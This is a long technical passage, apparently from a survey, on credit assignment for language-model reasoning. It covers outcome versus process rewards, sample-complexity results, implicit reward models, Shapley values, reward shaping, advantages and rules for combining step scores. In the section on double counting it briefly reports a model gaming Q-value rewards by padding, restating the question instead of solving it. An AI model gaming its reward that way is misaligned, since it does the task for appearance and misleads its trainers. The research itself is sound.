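The summed-reward and regret accounts predict different choices between unfinished chains. Suppose someone compares the opening "12 × 15 = 180" with "12 × 15 = 170", and the only reward is 1 point at the end if every step is valid. Neither opening has received any reward yet, so summed reward predicts that people will choose each equally often. The regret is 0 for the first opening and 1 for the second, because no continuation can make the second chain valid. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did.

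The accounts agree for finished chains on the same problem. The regrets of a chain's steps telescope to V* of the problem minus the verdict, so the chain with the better verdict has the lower regret. Since regrets add up, they are not an alternative to additivity. They also depend on the prefix, and under "right answer" they are as awkward as advantages, because subtracting correctly from 170 has a regret of 1.

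### Recovering rewards from totals

Jia and colleagues asked what a learner can do with a number for each chain. They assume that this number, R, is the sum of hidden step rewards, and that the true reward function is among the candidates the learner considers. The learner then chooses the candidate r that minimises

the sum, over all chains in the data, of [r(z₁) + … + r(z_H) − R]²,

where H is the number of steps. This is ordinary least-squares regression. The learner fits r on half of the data, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half, and passes the result to any algorithm that needs step rewards.

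Assuming that a chain's value is the sum of its step rewards has a large effect on the result. If the four chains for 12 × 15 − 30 are equally common and the candidates are context-free, the best fit to "right answer" gives every chain a total of 0.5, with the same reward for right and wrong steps. The best fit to "every step valid" gives the flawless chain 0.75, each chain with one error 0.25, and the chain with two errors −0.25. Each of these totals is off by 0.25, but the flawless chain still ranks first.

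When the assumptions hold, the first theorem in the paper limits the damage from not seeing the step rewards. For any policy, the difference between its true average total and the average calculated from the fitted rewards is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than a constant times

H^1.5 × √(C × log(K/δ) / n),

where n is the number of chains and K is the number of candidate reward functions. Four times as much data halves the bound, and doubling the length of the chains multiplies it by about 2.8.

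C measures state-action coverage, which is how well the data represents the policy under evaluation. Each pair of a state and a possible step has a ratio, which is the probability that this policy reaches the state and takes the step, divided by the probability that the data-collecting policy does so. C is the largest of these ratios. Suppose a chain has ten steps with two options each, the data-collecting policy chooses at random, and the policy under evaluation always takes the first option. If the state is only the position in the chain, every ratio is at most 2. The corresponding ratio for whole chains is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Jia and colleagues proved that the smaller number is enough for learning from totals, although conventional wisdom held that such learning depends on the larger one.

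This benefit disappears when a language model's state is the whole prefix. The prefix and the last step together make up the entire chain, so the state-action ratio at that step is also 1,024. The theorem helps most when many chains pass through the same states, as they would here if the state were only the number reached so far.

It is also loose to say that the theorem guarantees "recovering" step rewards, because its guarantee is about the average totals of policies. If a learner adds 5 to the reward for every multiplication and subtracts 5 from the reward for every subtraction, all the totals stay the same. This doesn't affect the choice between policies, but it changes how much credit the multiplication appears to deserve.

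### How many verdicts does a learner need?

Jia and colleagues concluded that if process supervision works better in practice, it is probably because of the algorithms and not because verdicts on whole chains lack information. Later papers report much less favourable results for such verdicts.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated more exactly how many chains a learner needs. If the total reward is the sum of the step rewards and coverage is good, getting within ε of the best policy takes on the order of H⁴/ε² chains, where H is the number of steps. Doubling the number of steps therefore multiplies the requirement by 16. Their lower bound has the same form, so no algorithm can do fundamentally better. This bound holds even when there are only two possible actions and their results are certain, so the extra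 chains are needed because many rewards are compressed into one number. Comparisons between chains lead to the same dependence on H.

Ren and Xie proved that a learner may need far more chains, on the order of 2^H, when the verdict is "every step succeeds", even with good state-action coverage. Suppose someone has a record of 1,000 random attempts to open a lock with 20 two-position dials, showing whether each attempt worked. Every position of every dial appears in about half of the attempts, but the chance that at least one attempt succeeded is only about 0.1%. If the record instead showed how many dials were right each time, a few dozen attempts would normally be enough to work out the combination.

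The lock is consistent with Jia and colleagues' result. Its verdict can be written as a sum of step rewards if the reward for each dial depends on all the earlier ones, but the state must then include the whole prefix. The difficulty is then coverage, because random attempts contain the correct sequence only about once in a million, which raises C from 2 to about a million.

Emadi studied a different task, which is to find out from outcomes whether an early step was good or bad. Immediately after the step, the two possibilities lead to different states, and Δ² measures how different they are. Later steps blur this difference, because some good chains go wrong and some bad ones recover. If each later step preserves at most a fraction η of the difference, no more than η^k × Δ² remains after k steps. The number of outcomes needed for a test with total error ε is at least

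(1 − ε)² / (η^k × Δ²).

With η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,600 outcomes for a step 50 steps before the end and about 305,000 for one 100 steps before the end. Stronger blurring greatly reduces how far back steps can be judged. In Emadi's example, a million outcomes are enough to judge steps up to 110 steps back when η is 0.9, but only up to 32 steps back when η is 0.7.

A check partway through a chain reduces the distance. Judging a 100-step chain at its midpoint as well as at the end lowers the requirement for the first step from about 305,000 to about 1,600. Emadi proved that, for a fixed number of checks and constant blurring, even spacing is best for the hardest step.

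Sampling more continuations from the same prefix is less effective. Emadi calculates that if their outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, even 500 continuations provide no more information than five independent ones. In a test on GSM8K, the correlation was about 0.49, so any number of continuations would provide no more information than about two independent ones. But continuations sampled independently from one fixed prefix are uncorrelated given that prefix, so the limit makes more sense for judging a kind of step across many problems than for estimating the value of one particular prefix.

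Emadi's bound also applies only to tests that use the outcome labels alone. A reward model takes the steps as input, and has usually been trained on some arithmetic already. It may be able to detect that 12 × 15 is not 170 without needing thousands of outcome labels.

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) compared outcome and process supervision for training a verifier, a model that judges whether a chain reaches the right answer. For chains of n steps, outcome supervision is supposed to require about n/ln n times as many examples as process supervision, or about 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100. The result depends on chain non-redundancy, the condition that two models can produce the same distribution of final answers through different intermediate steps. Without this condition, Guo finds no difference beyond constant factors.

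The figure of 6.7 is a prediction. On problems from the MATH dataset, where chains averaged 14.3 steps, the observed ratio was 4.8. The formula predicts 5.4 for that length, or about 4.1 after adjusting for errors in the step labels. One ratio at one average length can't establish the formula, because dividing the number of steps by 3 would fit just as well. The theorem's two error bounds also differ only by a logarithmic factor, so they do not by themselves imply a ratio of n/ln n.

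| Source | What the learner has to produce | Main condition | Cost of seeing only whole-chain verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | a good policy | total is a sum, good coverage | at most polynomial in H |
| Ren and Xie | a good policy | total is a sum, good coverage | order of H⁴/ε² chains |
| Ren and Xie | a good policy | success requires every step to succeed | up to order of 2^H chains |
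| Emadi | a judgement of one early step | later steps blur the difference | exponential in the distance to the end |
| Guo | a verifier | chain non-redundancy | about n/ln n times as many examples |

These results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Guo points out that a factor of n/ln n is compatible with Jia and colleagues' theorem, which ignores polynomial factors. Emadi says the theorem does not apply to chains in which any step may fail, because coverage gets exponentially worse as the chain grows. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly reports a fundamental separation between the two kinds of feedback when the learner has to collect its own data.

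The remaining disagreement is about which conditions describe a reasoning chain. A long proof judged by whether every step is valid looks more like the lock than a sum of step rewards. But the exponential lower bounds describe the hardest cases that meet their conditions, and a language model that already knows some mathematics may never face a case that hard.

### Implicit process reward models

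An implicit process reward model tries to get step rewards from verdicts without any step labels. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*. It uses two language models, a fixed reference model and a copy that training changes. The reward for a token is

β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model),

where β is a positive constant. The probability of a whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithms add up. The total reward is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the trained model makes the whole chain. Training adjusts this total until it predicts whether the final answer is right, and the developer then reads off the part that belongs to each step.

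The weakness is that training constrains only the total reward, not how it is divided among the steps. Suppose the reference model gives a correct multiplication and the correct subtraction after it a probability of 0.4 each, so the chain has a probability of 0.16. One trained model raises only the first probability to 0.8, and another raises only the second to 0.8. Both double the probability of the chain to 0.32. If β is 1, both give the chain a total reward of log 2, or about 0.69, and predict a right answer with a probability of 0.67. But the first model gives all the credit to the multiplication, and the second gives it all to the subtraction.

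Exact totals for every possible chain would determine the local credits, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, but a training set contains only a tiny fraction of those chains. Gao and colleagues therefore call the local credits "weakly identified" and warn that they may reflect formatting or other features that happen to correlate with success. The problem gets worse if a trainer uses the model to score many tokens that the policy could have generated but did not.

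### Repairs from 2026

Gao and colleagues kept the ratio of probabilities but trained the score of every prefix. They labelled each prefix with the verdict on its whole chain. A single label can mislead, since a correct multiplication gets a 0 if the model then subtracts wrongly. Over many chains, the labels average to the prefix value, which was 0.9 after a correct multiplication in the earlier example. The credit for a step comes from the change in score between one prefix and the next.

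The method was tested on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The middle row of the table is for a reward model that learned the same kind of ratio from comparisons between responses.

| Reward model | Finding the first error (ProcessBench F1) | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit process reward model | 25.4 | 26.3% |
| Trained on comparisons | 27.8 | 25.1% |
| Prefix-value model | 39.1 | 28.1% |

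The improvement was much larger for finding errors than for choosing between finished chains. This fits the diagnosis, because the older methods trained the total reward but only loosely constrained how it was divided into steps. Gao and colleagues caution that their scores are not calibrated probabilities. The reward model also needs new data as the policy changes, because the labels depend on how a particular policy continues a chain.

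Nikulkov made a similar change to reward models trained on comparisons. Temporally coherent reward modelling keeps the Bradley–Terry loss on the final score and adds two penalties. One applies when an earlier token's score is far from the final score, and the other when neighbouring tokens have very different scores. In theory, the best score for each token is then the expected final score given the text so far. Each token's credit is the change in score from the previous token, and the credits add up to the final score.

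In one test, the prompt asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and the response had 10 instead of 8. An ordinary reward model produced noisy scores throughout. The new model's score fell sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered over the later numbers, which were correct.

Nikulkov also measured how often each model could identify the better of two responses from their first halves. For Qwen3-32B, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on complete responses stayed almost the same, at 93.5% and 93.6%. The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 50% to 88.9%, but 50% is closer to where smaller models started. On ProcessBench, an 8-billion-parameter version scored an average F1 of 44.9, compared with 43.2 for the best implicit model. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on step labels scored 78.3. Part of that gap may be due to size, but learning from outcomes had clearly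 not matched learning from step labels in this comparison.

Both repairs divide a chain's value among its steps by defining a step's credit as a change in expected success. Neither measures whether the step is sound. Nikulkov acknowledges that the scores measure the expected outcome of continuing from a prefix, not the prefix's intrinsic quality.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* proposes a method called learnable credit assignment. It argues against adding or averaging step scores because this gives every step equal credit, and against estimating success from continuations because a step's score then depends on what comes later. It assumes that a chain is wrong if and only if at least one of its prefixes contains an error. The reward model estimates the probability of an error in each prefix, and training compares a combination of these estimates with the verdict on the chain.

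Combining the estimates by taking the largest failed in early experiments. The last prefix contains the whole chain, so the model learned to judge only that prefix and gave meaningless scores to the others. A weighted average that gives higher estimates more weight solved this problem. For example, estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 have a plain average of 0.4, while one moderately strong weighting gives 0.87 and still lets the earlier prefixes affect the result a little.

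The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the best possible model trained this way labels every prefix correctly. It also reports better results than other outcome-trained reward models at finding errors and choosing solutions. But the proof requires a chain to be judged "wrong" whenever one of its prefixes is wrong, and the experiments judge chains only by their final answers. The chain that reaches 150 through two errors is therefore judged "right", and training on it teaches the reward model that "12 × 15 = 170" contains no error. Such chains could be a serious source of noise on hard problems, where right answers more often come with faulty working.

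### Dividing a verdict with the Shapley value

Even if a verdict applies to the whole chain, one might still want to divide it fairly among the steps. In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Suppose the members join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in earnings when they join. A member's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible joining orders.

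For reasoning, the members can be the steps. For example, the flawless solution to 12 × 15 − 30 has two steps and receives the verdict "every step valid". We can start with both steps wrong and correct them one at a time.

| Order of correction | Credit for the multiplication | Credit for the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication first | 0 | 1 |
| Subtraction first | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

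The first correction never changes the verdict, and the second always raises it from 0 to 1. Each step therefore gets one half, and in a flawless chain of 100 steps each would get 0.01. Rewards based on the order in which the steps were written use only the first row, so they can give the full value to the final step.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists three properties that make this division attractive. Members who contribute equally get equal credit, members who make no difference get none, and the credits add up to the total. A fourth condition is that when two totals are added together, each member's credit is the sum of its credits for the two. Only one division meets all four conditions.

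The result still depends on what it means for a step to be missing. If it means the step is wrong, the starting verdict under "right answer" is 1, because the two errors cancel out. Correcting one step lowers the verdict to 0 and correcting the other raises it back to 1, so each step gets −1 in one order and +1 in the other, an average of 0. If it means the step is left out, and an incomplete solution counts as 0, each step gets one half. A trainer has to choose between these meanings before calculating the rewards.

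A correct subtraction that gets a credit of one half in one chain can get a different credit in another. In the chain that ends in 140, the subtraction is correct but the verdict is 0. Getting only the subtraction right doesn't change that verdict, so the subtraction gets no credit. The Shapley value is a principled way to divide a particular verdict among the steps, but a step's share depends on the chain, as with other context-dependent rewards.

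An exact calculation requires a verdict for every combination of steps, which is 1,048,576 verdicts for a chain of 20 steps. Averaging over a random sample of orders requires fewer verdicts but gives only an estimate. Some combinations are also hard to judge because they leave out a step needed to understand a later line.

Researchers have nevertheless begun to use Shapley values. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, lists them among its game-theoretic methods. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* applies them to systems of several language models, where removing a whole model is easier to interpret than removing a reasoning step. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) uses a related value in general reinforcement learning, aiming to separate actions that caused a good result from those that merely preceded one.

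*SCAR* (2025) applies the Shapley value within a single response. It divides the text into units, calculates each unit's share of the reward model's final score, and gives the policy that share as a reward when it finishes writing the unit. A trainer can use these rewards in place of the final reward or keep part of the final reward at the end. Grouping tokens makes the calculation more manageable, since a 200-token response divided into 10 units has 1,024 combinations instead of 2²⁰⁰. However, the policy gets no separate credit for the tokens within a unit.

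## Can a step be rewarded for raising the chance of success?

A trainer can reward each step for how much it raises the chance of success. This reward is the step's advantage, which is the prefix value after the step minus the value before it. Gao et al. and Nikulkov used differences of this kind to repair reward models trained on judgements of whole chains.

In the running example, the policy multiplies correctly with probability 0.8 and subtracts correctly with probability 0.9, and its starting value under "right answer" is 0.74. The two steps of the flawless chain receive +0.16 and +0.10, while those of the chain with two errors receive −0.64 and +0.90. Both chains total 0.26, which is the verdict (1) minus the starting value (0.74).

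The second error receives a reward nine times as large as the correct subtraction in the flawless chain, but only because the first error had left the policy with a 10% chance of success. After a correct multiplication, the same subtraction mistake receives a reward of −0.90.

This oddity comes from the verdict. Under "every step valid", the starting value is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A wrong multiplication reduces it to 0, so that step gets a reward of −0.72, and neither subtraction is rewarded or penalized afterwards.

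At any prefix, the advantages of the policy's possible next steps average to zero when weighted by the steps' probabilities. For the multiplication, 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × (−0.64) = 0. An advantage therefore compares a step with what the policy usually does at that point. If the policy multiplied correctly 99% of the time, the correct multiplication would earn only 0.008.

### Shaping rewards without changing the goal

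In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general result about adding rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. Their method is potential-based shaping. As Zhang and colleagues present it in *Linking Process to Outcome*, the trainer chooses a potential Φ, which gives every state a number, and replaces the reward R for a step with

R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state),

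where γ is the discount on later rewards. Any policy that is best under the new rewards is also best under the old ones.

In the simplest case, with no discount (γ = 1), the intermediate potentials cancel, so the added rewards sum to Φ(end) − Φ(start) over a whole chain. All chains for a problem start from the same state. If every finished chain has a potential of 0, shaping therefore lowers every total by the same amount, Φ(start), and does not change the ranking of policies.

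Advantages are a special case in which the original reward is the final verdict and the potential is the prefix value. In the flawless chain, the multiplication step gets a reward of 0 + 0.9 − 0.74 = 0.16, and the subtraction step gets 1 + 0 − 0.9 = 0.10.

Ordinary bonuses don't have this protection. If a trainer gives 0.1 points for every line that checks earlier work, a chain with twenty checks gets 2 points from them, twice the reward for a right answer. With a potential, the last step subtracts whatever the chain has gained along the way.

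The guarantee is about the best policy, which training may never find. It also holds for bad potentials, and applies even to the arbitrary rewards in the earlier table, which gave 7 points for a wrong multiplication.

### Why changes in value work better than values

Jia and colleagues proved a version of this result for advantages. Take any policy μ, however bad, and use its advantages as step rewards for another policy π. Then

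average total reward of π = average verdict for π − average verdict for μ.

The last term does not depend on π, so the policy with the highest total reward also has the highest average verdict. In practice a trainer has only estimates of μ's advantages. Jia and colleagues show that the resulting loss has an upper limit, which grows with the error of the estimates, the number of steps and the worst gap in the data's coverage.

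Rewarding each step with the prefix value after it, without subtracting the value before it, can lead to the wrong policy. In reinforcement learning, the prefix value after a step is called a Q-value. Jia and colleagues give a two-step counterexample, which we can adapt to problem solving. The model first chooses a shortcut or a routine method, then works carefully or carelessly. The policy μ always takes the shortcut and always works carelessly.

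| Method | Work | Verdict | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | careful | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Shortcut | careless | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Routine | careful | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Routine | careless | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

The best choice is careful work with the shortcut, but the Q-values favour the routine method, which loses 1/3, because they count the same success twice. The Q-value for choosing the routine method already includes the 1/2 that μ would later get, and the Q-value for the work includes it again. An advantage avoids this by subtracting what earlier steps have already received.

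Double counting also rewards padding. If a prefix has a value of 0.9, a line that only restates the question leaves the value at 0.9 and earns another 0.9. *Rewarding Progress* reports that a model trained with a strong policy's Q-values as rewards learned to rephrase the question instead of solving it.

### Estimating the chance of success

Prefix values have to be estimated, usually by having a model finish the chain many times. Math-Shepherd, published in 2024, made this a standard way to label steps without having people mark them individually. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how a language model, the "completer", continues from a prefix N times. If M of the continuations reach the known right answer, the estimated prefix value is M/N.

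Math-Shepherd sampled continuations from every step, so a chain of 20 steps with eight continuations each needs 160. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this number with a binary search. It tests a prefix near the middle of a faulty chain, finds which half contains the first error, and repeats the test there. About five prefixes are enough for 20 steps. But the search can miss an error that the model made and repaired before the point it tests.

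Researchers turn the estimates into labels in several ways. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* distinguishes a soft label, the share of continuations that succeed, from a hard label, which is 1 if at least one succeeds. *Learning to Reason via Self-Iterative Process Feedback for Small Language Models* (2024) instead marks a step as correct if the number of successes exceeds a threshold, on the assumption that a step is probably correct if it often leads to the right result.

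That assumption fails for both wrong and correct steps. After "12 × 15 = 170", each continuation in the running example still has a 10% chance of reaching 150. With ten continuations, the hard label marks the wrong multiplication as correct about 65% of the time, and with 50 it does so more than 99% of the time. Requiring six successes out of ten would almost always reject the error, but it would also almost always reject a correct first step in a problem so difficult that the completer solves it only 10% of the time.

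*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes a process reward model, which is supposed to judge whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts whether the chain will reach the right answer. Labels from sampled continuations measure future success, so a reward model trained on them becomes something like a value model. According to the paper, this may limit how well the reward model performs and generalises.

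*SCAN* (2025) describes these labels as noisy and notes that having a language model judge the steps directly can reduce the noise. Some of the noise is sampling error, which more continuations would remove. The rest would remain. The wrong multiplication and the correct step in the difficult problem both have a true prefix value of 0.1, so no number of continuations can distinguish them.

### Who should continue the chain?

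*Rewarding Progress* argues that the purpose of step rewards is to improve final answers, not mainly to measure correctness, and that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer. On this view, step rewards can rightly measure future success, as long as they reflect what the step added.

The paper illustrates this with beam search, which extends several prefixes at once and keeps only the most promising. Suppose the search has two prefixes, with values of 0.60 and 0.30, and room for two continuations. Two steps from the stronger prefix lead to values of 0.70 and 0.55, and a step from the weaker one leads to 0.50. Selecting by value keeps the step that reduced 0.60 to 0.55 and drops the one that raised 0.30 to 0.50. Scoring by value plus advantage gives the three steps 0.80, 0.50 and 0.70, so the search now keeps the step from the weaker prefix.

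The trainer still has to decide whose chance of success to measure. In reinforcement learning, the advantages of the policy being trained add nothing to rewards for right answers. Training on final answers already favours a step to the extent that the policy does better after it than after the alternatives. An advantage measures the same difference, so adding it makes the average update larger without changing its direction.

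*Rewarding Progress* therefore uses a separate policy, the prover, to measure progress. A very strong prover is a poor choice. If it always corrects an error such as 12 × 15 = 170, its chance of success is 1 both before and after the error, so the error brings no penalty. A prover that never succeeds is equally uninformative, because no step changes its chance of success from 0.

A simple way to get a prover of the right strength is to give the policy several attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the best of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose one possible step leaves the policy with a 30% chance of success and another with 10%.

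| Prover | Chance after the better step | Chance after the worse step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Best of 32 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Four attempts separate the steps much better than one or 32. According to a theorem in the paper, a prover is more helpful if its advantages vary widely among the steps the policy might take, and less helpful if they conflict with the policy's own advantages. The prover can be weaker than the policy it helps to train.

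The guarantee from Jia and colleagues does not fully cover this method, because it applies to a policy that maximises the prover's advantages over the whole chain. The update in *Rewarding Progress* scores a step by the policy's own chance of success after it, plus a multiple of the step's progress under the prover. This can favour the wrong step. In the shortcut example, suppose the careless policy is the prover and the policy in training has learned to work carefully. With a multiple of 1, the shortcut scores 1 + 0 = 1 and the routine method scores 2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6. The update favours the routine method because of the careless prover's progress, although the careful policy would do better with the shortcut. *Rewarding Progress* warns about provers that, like this one, rank steps very differently from the policy.

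### Measured gains from progress rewards

The researchers tested the method on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, using competition problems from MATH. They compared beam search guided by progress rewards with best-of-N selection by an outcome reward model. Beam search was over 8% more accurate. It also needed less computation to reach the same accuracy, but the size of the reduction is unclear because the abstract gives a factor of 1.5 to 5 and the main text gives 5 to 10.

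Provers of medium strength worked best, as the theory predicts. For the 2-billion-parameter model, a prover that took the best of 4 attempts worked better than one that took the best of 2 or the best of 32. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the larger model itself.

In reinforcement learning, earlier work with automatically labelled process reward models had improved on outcome reward models by only 1–2%. Progress rewards increased accuracy by more than 7% over training with an outcome reward model. With them, the 2-billion-parameter model needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. The best prover for both the 2- and 9-billion-parameter policies was the original 2-billion-parameter model, even though the policies soon outperformed it.

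The gain probably comes from better exploration. Training on final answers makes every step of a failed chain less probable, whereas a progress reward can still reinforce good early steps. After training with the outcome reward model, the 2-billion-parameter model was less likely to solve a problem at least once in 64 or more attempts than it was before reinforcement learning. With progress rewards, it did better than the outcome-trained model at every number of attempts up to 128.

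These are substantial improvements, but the models are small and date from 2024. The experiments also measured only the accuracy of final answers, so they don't show that the reasoning became sounder.

### Conditional rewards and penalties for drift

The conditional reward model in *Linking Process to Outcome* scores a chain without a prover. It gives step t a reward of log(1 − e(t)), where e(t) is the estimated probability that the chain goes wrong at that step, given that it has not gone wrong before. Training on a chain with a right answer raises the estimated probability that no step went wrong, while training on a chain with a wrong answer lowers it and teaches the model to place the first error at the labelled step. The labels come from Math-Shepherd, so they still depend on the completer that continued those chains.

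Zhang and colleagues derive the reward from potential-based shaping. Their potential is the logarithm of the estimated probability that no step has gone wrong so far. But they include no separate reward for a right answer, so a chain's step rewards add up to its final potential. This total varies from chain to chain, so the 1999 guarantee does not apply.

The logarithm can also change which policy is best. Suppose one policy always writes chains with an estimated 50% chance of being right. A second policy writes chains with a 90% chance half the time and a 20% chance the other half, for an average of 55%. Their average rewards are −0.69 and −0.86, so training would favour the policy with the lower chance of success.

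Methods for choosing among solutions could still improve a lot. When Zhang and colleagues sampled 128 solutions to each MATH500 problem from a small Qwen model, at least one was correct for 90.2% of the problems. The conditional model picked a correct solution for 56.6% of the problems, and the best alternative did so for 55.8%.

*PRL* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) derives step rewards without a separate reward model. It divides a common training objective among the steps. That objective is the verdict minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model, and the penalty is based on KL divergence, a measure of how differently two models assign probabilities. According to the abstract, the method improves average accuracy and the chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* builds a similar penalty into a process reward model.

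In a rewritten version of the paper, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, work out the division for group-relative training, where every token in a chain gets the same adjustment for the verdict. They subtract a penalty that differs between tokens:

weight of a token = adjustment for the chain − β × (log ratios of this token and all later ones),

where each log ratio compares the token's probability under the policy and under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a chain of two tokens has an adjustment of 1, log ratios of 0.2 and 0.5, and a β of 0.1. The opening token has a weight of 1 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.93, and the final token has a weight of 0.95. The opening token shares responsibility for later drift because it affects what the model writes next.

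This method improved the chance of solving a problem within 16 attempts in the paper's main test with a larger model. But it divides only the penalty among the tokens, so a correct multiplication and a wrong subtraction in the same chain still get the same credit for the final answer.

Yao and colleagues also show that group-relative training with right-or-wrong verdicts in effect maximises 2 arcsin √p, where p is the chance of success, rather than p itself. The reward for raising p therefore depends on how high p already is, and is greatest when p is near 0 or 1. Increasing p by one percentage point adds about 0.033 to 2 arcsin √p when p is 10% and 0.020 when p is 50%.

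### Is a step's advantage a value for its own sake?

A step's advantage depends on which policy would continue the chain, so the same step can get different rewards even when the finished chains are identical. Under "right answer", the correct multiplication gets a reward of 0.16 if the policy subtracts correctly 90% of the time, about 0.20 if it does so 99% of the time, and zero if the policy is a prover that always recovers from errors.

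This resembles conditionalism, the view that a part's value for its own sake can change with the whole it belongs to. But here a step's value changes with the policy even when the chain stays the same. A conditionalist could reply that value for its own sake can also depend on things outside the whole, as the value of Lincoln's pen depends on its history. So a step's dependence on the policy for its value does not by itself show that the value is only instrumental.

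A more revealing test is whether something else could replace the step without loss. A bus could replace the train if it reached the gallery at the same time, but someone who values Lincoln's pen for its own sake would not accept an identical pen from a shop. Steps rewarded by their advantage are replaceable in the way the train is. A line that derives 180 and a line that guesses it earn the same reward if the policy is equally likely to succeed after either.

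A step can earn a reward even if the chain ends in a wrong answer. In the chain that ends in 160, the correct multiplication still earns 0.16 because it made a correct answer more likely.

Conditionalists have a better case under "every step valid", because the soundness of each step is then part of what the judge assesses. But the correct multiplication earns 0.18 if the policy subtracts correctly 90% of the time and 0.198 if it does so 99% of the time, even though the multiplication is equally sound in both cases. The reward is higher because the whole chain is more likely to succeed.

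If a conditionalist tried to avoid this dependence by considering only the continuation that the model actually wrote, every prefix value would equal the final verdict. Every advantage would then be 0, because a step earns credit only by comparison with other ways the chain might have gone.

Advantages are therefore best understood as measuring a step's instrumental value. This suits *Rewarding Progress*, which treats step rewards as a way to get more right answers. A trainer who also wants sound reasoning has to make it part of how the final result is judged.

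## How should step scores be combined into one score?

Best-of-N selection needs a combination rule to choose among several finished chains whose steps have been scored. The rule turns each chain's step scores into one number. Changing the rule can change which chain is selected, even if the chains and their step scores stay the same.

### Six rules and one comparison

Suppose a reward model scores steps from 0 to 1. One chain has ten steps that each score 0.95, and another has three steps that score 0.99, 0.70 and 0.99.

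| Rule | Ten-step chain | Three-step chain | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9.50 | 2.68 | ten steps |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.89 | ten steps |
| Product | 0.60 | 0.69 | three steps |
| Geometric mean | 0.95 | 0.88 | ten steps |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.70 | ten steps |
| Last score | 0.95 | 0.99 | three steps |

Every step with a positive score raises the sum, so a chain can win just by being longer. Ten poor steps scored 0.30 each would total 3.0 and beat the short chain. The mean removes this advantage but lets good steps make up for bad ones. If 99 steps in a chain of 100 score 1 and the other scores 0, the mean is still 0.99.

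Multiplying the step scores assumes that a chain is good only if every step is right. The product is the probability that every step is right, provided each score is the probability that its step is right given that the earlier steps are. Every extra step with a score below 1 lowers the product, and here ten scores slightly below 1 lower it more than one much lower score does. If the long chain had only seven steps, its product would be 0.70, slightly higher than the other chain's.

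The geometric mean of n scores is the nth root of their product. It measures quality per step and ignores how many chances there were to go wrong. If every step scores 0.95, the geometric mean is 0.95 for a chain of any length, while the product falls from 0.86 for three steps to 0.006 for 100.

Taking the minimum scores a chain by its weakest step alone. A chain whose lowest step score is 0.70 ties with a chain in which all ten steps score 0.70. Using only the last step's score ignores even more, so it makes sense only if that score already reflects the earlier steps.

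### Why a product is a kind of sum

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, as in the conditional reward model described earlier. The sum is about −0.38 for the short chain and −0.51 for the long one. Logarithms preserve the order of positive numbers, so the sum and the product rank chains the same way.

The product therefore treats steps as separable. Raising the middle step's score in the short chain from 0.70 to 0.84 makes the product 20% larger, whatever the other scores are. The same increase raises the minimum only because the middle step has the lowest score, and raising either of the other two scores would leave the minimum unchanged.

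If a right step scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the product of the scores exactly reproduces the verdict "every step valid". This is consistent with the earlier result that no context-free step rewards can reproduce that verdict, because 0 has no finite logarithm and the equivalent sum would need a reward of minus infinity for an error. With scores of 0.99 and 0.01, the logarithm of the product is a sum of finite rewards, but the product no longer matches the verdict. It is 0.0099 for a two-step chain with one error and 0.0001 for a chain with two, although the verdict on both is the same.

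Separability here refers to how the rule combines the step scores. It doesn't imply that each step can be scored in isolation, since most process reward models use the whole prefix to score a step.

If each step does have a fixed score, combining the scores by the minimum has the form of organicism, because the steps keep their scores but the chain's value is not their sum. The steps in the short chain score 0.99, 0.70 and 0.99, which add up to 2.68, but the whole chain is worth 0.70. An organicist who starts from the sum would have to add −1.98 for the combination.

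### When every step passes and the answer is wrong

Emadi looked at 50 reasoning chains for GSM8K problems to see how often good step scores accompany a wrong answer. An automated check tested whether each step's calculations were numerically consistent, and the chain's score was the share of steps that passed. Eight of the 50 chains scored at least 0.80 but had a wrong final answer.

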